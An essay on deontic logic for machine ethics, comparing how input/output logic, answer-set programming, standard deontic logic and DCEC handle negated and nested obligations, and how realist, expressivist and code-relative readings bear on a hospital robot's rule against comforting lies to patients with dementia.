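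Input/output norms are pairs of formulas without deontic operators, so the conditional loses its first "forbidden". The nearest norm, (¬l, ¬b), requires Ann not to get her brother to lie if she doesn't lie herself. Together with a ban on lying, (⊤, ¬l), it correctly forbids her to get him to lie under out₃, the operation that lets requirements serve as new conditions. But once Ann lies, the operation adds the requirement ¬l to the fact l, and this contradiction triggers every norm in the code, including any duty to sound the alarm in a fire. The constrained version avoids this by dropping the ban on lying, but then nothing triggers (¬l, ¬b), and the code no longer forbids Ann to get her brother to lie. In SDL and DCEC, it is still forbidden. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* notes that the constrained output omits violated obligations even though they are "in principle, still in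 force".

Because pairs have no negation, Makinson and van der Torre define weak permission as the absence of a prohibition from the output. A weak permission is therefore a statement about the code rather than a norm within it, so it cannot be the condition of another norm. Similarly, an engineer could represent Ann's moral beliefs as a separate code and check whether it forbids lying, but no norm could refer to the result.

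*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* bars negated operators because "not forbidden" can be written as "permitted". But its permissions can act as obligations, so if the program has to decide whether each action is done, "lying is not forbidden" makes Ann lie. The conditional loses its first "forbidden", just as the hazmat rule lost its "required". As a result, once Ann lies and the ban gives way, the constraint about her brother never applies. Even when she is honest, no answer set contains the conclusion that getting him to lie is forbidden, because constraints don't derive conclusions.

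Writing prohibitions as predicates preserves more. The rule `f_brother :- f_lie.` keeps both occurrences of "forbidden" and still works after Ann has lied. But it works in only one direction. The program doesn't derive `-f_lie` from `-f_brother`, though people can infer that lying is not forbidden if they know that getting your brother to lie is not forbidden.

### Obligations about obligations

The ASP paper also bars nested operators and describes this restriction as customary. Nesting can matter in SDL. The formula O(Op → p) means that it ought to be the case that if p is obligatory, p is done. It is not a theorem, although it sounds trivial. Suppose a hospital has no rule about gloves. A world where the hospital requires gloves and its robot ignores the rule can still be acceptable, because the robot breaks none of the actual hospital's rules. If p is "the robot wears gloves", then Op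 → p is false in that world, so O(Op → p) is false in the actual one.

The formula becomes valid if every acceptable world is also acceptable from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is also a theorem of Kanger's reduction if the reduction assumes that whatever is necessary is true, so the most plausible version of the reduction is stronger than SDL. With axiom K, the formula implies OOp → Op, which means that anything that ought to be obligatory already is. That may be true of morality, but a hospital's charter can require the board to adopt a glove rule it has not yet adopted.

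If the same worlds are acceptable from every world, as in the example of the care robot and the tablet, OOp and Op are equivalent. We then lose nothing by barring nested operators, but such a model cannot represent a code that requires its own amendment.

### What truth at a world requires

SDL can embed its operators because each formula is true or false at each world. ¬Fl, for example, is true wherever Fl is false. This looks like cognitivism, but the logic itself requires less. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, distinguishes four parts of a philosophical logic:

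- the formulas;
- their readings in ordinary language;
- the formal semantics, which interprets the formulas mathematically;
- an intuitive explanation of that semantics.

SDL's formal semantics uses two values and rules for calculating the value of a longer formula from the values of its parts. Anyone can apply these rules, whether or not they believe in moral facts. The idea that "true" means corresponding to a moral fact is part of the intuitive explanation of the semantics.

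Innala thinks deontic logics can be understood as formalising cognitive theories of obligation. On such theories some statements of obligation are true, which justifies negating them and using them in conditionals. He also argues that no deontic logic can be neutral, much as a logic of time for Newton's universe differs from one for Einstein's. This argument is convincing for rankings of worlds, since they can rule out unresolvable moral conflicts. It is less convincing for the use of two values, because a non-cognitivist may justify this differently.

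One candidate is minimalism about truth, on which calling a sentence true is just a way of asserting it. Someone who expresses disapproval by saying "lying is wrong" can then also say "it is true that lying is wrong". James Dreier objected with an invented word. Suppose people say "Bob is hiyo" to get Bob's attention, as they used to say "Hiyo, Bob!" We can add the usual rules of inference for "if", but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" means. The formal rules therefore show how a moral sentence interacts with others, but something else has to explain what its value represents.

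Dreier's example also applies to DCEC, which gives its operators meaning through rules of proof instead of possible worlds. Its rules for "if" and "not" would work just as well for "hiyo". R14 links obligations to intentions, but one of its premises is that the agent really has the obligation, and no rule determines when an engineer should accept that premise. A realist would accept it if the obligation is a moral fact, and someone applying a hospital's code would accept it if the code contains the obligation.

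### Constraints and commands

R. M. Hare observed that commands have something like a logic. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "it is raining" together give "take an umbrella", much as "if it is raining, you will take an umbrella" and "it is raining" give "you will take an umbrella". But a command cannot go inside the "if" clause, so "if take an umbrella, it is raining" makes no sense.

Input/output norms and ASP constraints have the same limitation, since their conditions contain no deontic operators. They therefore fit the view that norms are commands, which Piazza and Sabatini take for granted. This fit only weakly supports non-cognitivism about morality. Moral sentences, unlike commands, make sense in "if" clauses, so a formalism that fits commands this closely may be a poor fit for moral judgements. It is better suited to a hospital's instructions to its robot.

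Someone who writes norms as constraints does not have to be a non-cognitivist. Makinson and van der Torre's method only needs to "avoid assuming that conditional norms bear truth-values", so a realist who believes that lying is truly wrong can still program a ban on it as a filter on plans.

### An expressivist account of embedding

Expressivists are non-cognitivists who explain moral sentences by the attitudes those sentences express. Simon Blackburn proposed that the conditional about lying expresses approval of letting one attitude, disapproval of getting your brother to lie, "follow upon" another, disapproval of lying. Anyone who approves of this and disapproves of lying, but doesn't disapprove of getting their brother to lie, has clashing attitudes. Critics reply that a clash is not a contradiction. "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" also involves a clash, yet both halves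 could be true.

Negation is harder for expressivists. There are three ways to add "not" to "Ann believes that lying is wrong", and DCEC can express all three.

| Belief | In DCEC | As an attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not believe that lying is wrong | ¬B(O(¬lie)) | she does not disapprove of lying |
| Ann believes that not lying is wrong | B(O(lie)) | she disapproves of not lying |
| Ann believes that lying is not wrong | B(¬O(¬lie)) | ? |

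No form of disapproval corresponds to the last row. A robot that stored Ann's morality as a list of things she disapproves of could not tell whether she thinks lying is fine or hasn't made up her mind. Mark Schroeder's solution is to treat "lying is wrong" as expressing support for blaming people for lying. Ann can then support not blaming people for lying, and that attitude matches the last row. Schroeder doubted that this approach could be extended to tense and to words like "all" and "must".

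Allan Gibbard's solution is closer to SDL. He pairs each possible world with each complete and consistent set of norms, and represents a judgement by the pairs it rules out. Suppose Ann is certain about the facts, so that only the norms vary:

| Set of norms | Lying | Getting your brother to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | forbidden | permitted |
| 3 | permitted | forbidden |
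| 4 | permitted | permitted |

"Lying is forbidden" rules out sets 3 and 4, and the conditional rules out set 2. That leaves only set 1, on which getting your brother to lie is forbidden, so Geach's argument is valid. Ann rules out sets 1 and 2 if she thinks lying is permissible, and none if she is undecided.

We can turn this into an SDL model by treating each pair as a world and letting its norms determine which worlds are acceptable from it. The no-conflict axiom holds as long as each set of norms can be obeyed in full. An expressivist can therefore use truth at a world without being a cognitivist. Philosophers still dispute whether Gibbard's account explains negation. Charlow (2013), in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem*, argues that Gibbard's account faces at least one version of Geach's challenge, and that a form of expressivism drawing on the semantics of imperatives does not.

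The pairs do not favour expressivism, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realist who is unsure which acts are wrong could use the different sets of norms to represent what the moral facts might be. Relativists can adapt the pairs too.

### One model read three ways

Let c stand for "the robot tells a patient with dementia a comforting lie", and suppose a hospital uses an SDL model in which Fc is true. This means that the robot tells no such lie in any acceptable world. There are at least three ways to understand "acceptable":

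- On a realist reading, which is also cognitivist, acceptable worlds are those in which everyone does what morality requires. Fc describes a moral fact.
- On an expressivist reading, they are the worlds allowed by the norms that the speaker accepts. Asserting Fc expresses her acceptance of a norm against such lies.
- On a code-relative reading, they are the worlds that comply with the hospital's code. Fc is a norm-proposition, true if the code forbids such lies.

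The proofs are the same on all three readings because SDL requires only that some worlds be acceptable, whatever makes them so.

It is a further assumption that the same worlds are acceptable from every world. Fc is then true even at worlds where the hospital never adopted a rule about lying. Realists expect this, since they think moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinions, but the assumption doesn't require realism. An expressivist can also disapprove of lies told in worlds where everybody approves of them, and the hospital's lawyer can ask whether an act in another world would have broken the hospital's actual code. If she wants to know which duties people would have had under another code, she needs to let the acceptable worlds vary from world to world.

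The readings matter more when something goes wrong.

| Situation | Realist | Expressivist | Code-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model matches the code, but the lies turn out to help patients | Fc may be false | she may stop accepting Fc | Fc is true |
| Another robot derives ¬Fc | one of the robots is wrong | nobody can consistently accept both | both may be right |
| The robot lies in May, and the hospital lifts the ban in June | the lie may never have been wrong | she judges the lie by the norms she accepts now | the lie broke the code |

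What counts as a moral error affects how engineers test the robot. On the code-relative reading, they have finished testing once the model matches the hospital's code. On the other readings, they also have to ask whether the code is right, and evidence about patients' distress may bear on the answer. An expressivist who changes her mind can call her earlier view mistaken, just as a realist can.

Suppose the other robot comes from a home-care company whose code permits comforting lies, and the two robots share a database. If the database stores Fc and ¬Fc without labels, they contradict each other, and SDL can derive any formula from them. On the code-relative reading, labelling each verdict with its code solves the problem. A realist or an expressivist can use the labels too, but still has to decide whether the patient should hear the lie. Pigozzi and van der Torre include merging and revising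 normative systems among their fifteen challenges for deontic logic.

After the code is revised, the program must keep the old code and its dates so that a compliance officer can check which rules were in force in May. To decide whether it wronged the patient, the hospital should judge the May lie by its best current moral view, which may be neither the old code nor the new one. Realists and expressivists disagree about what makes a moral view the best one, but both would have the hospital reconsider the May lie.
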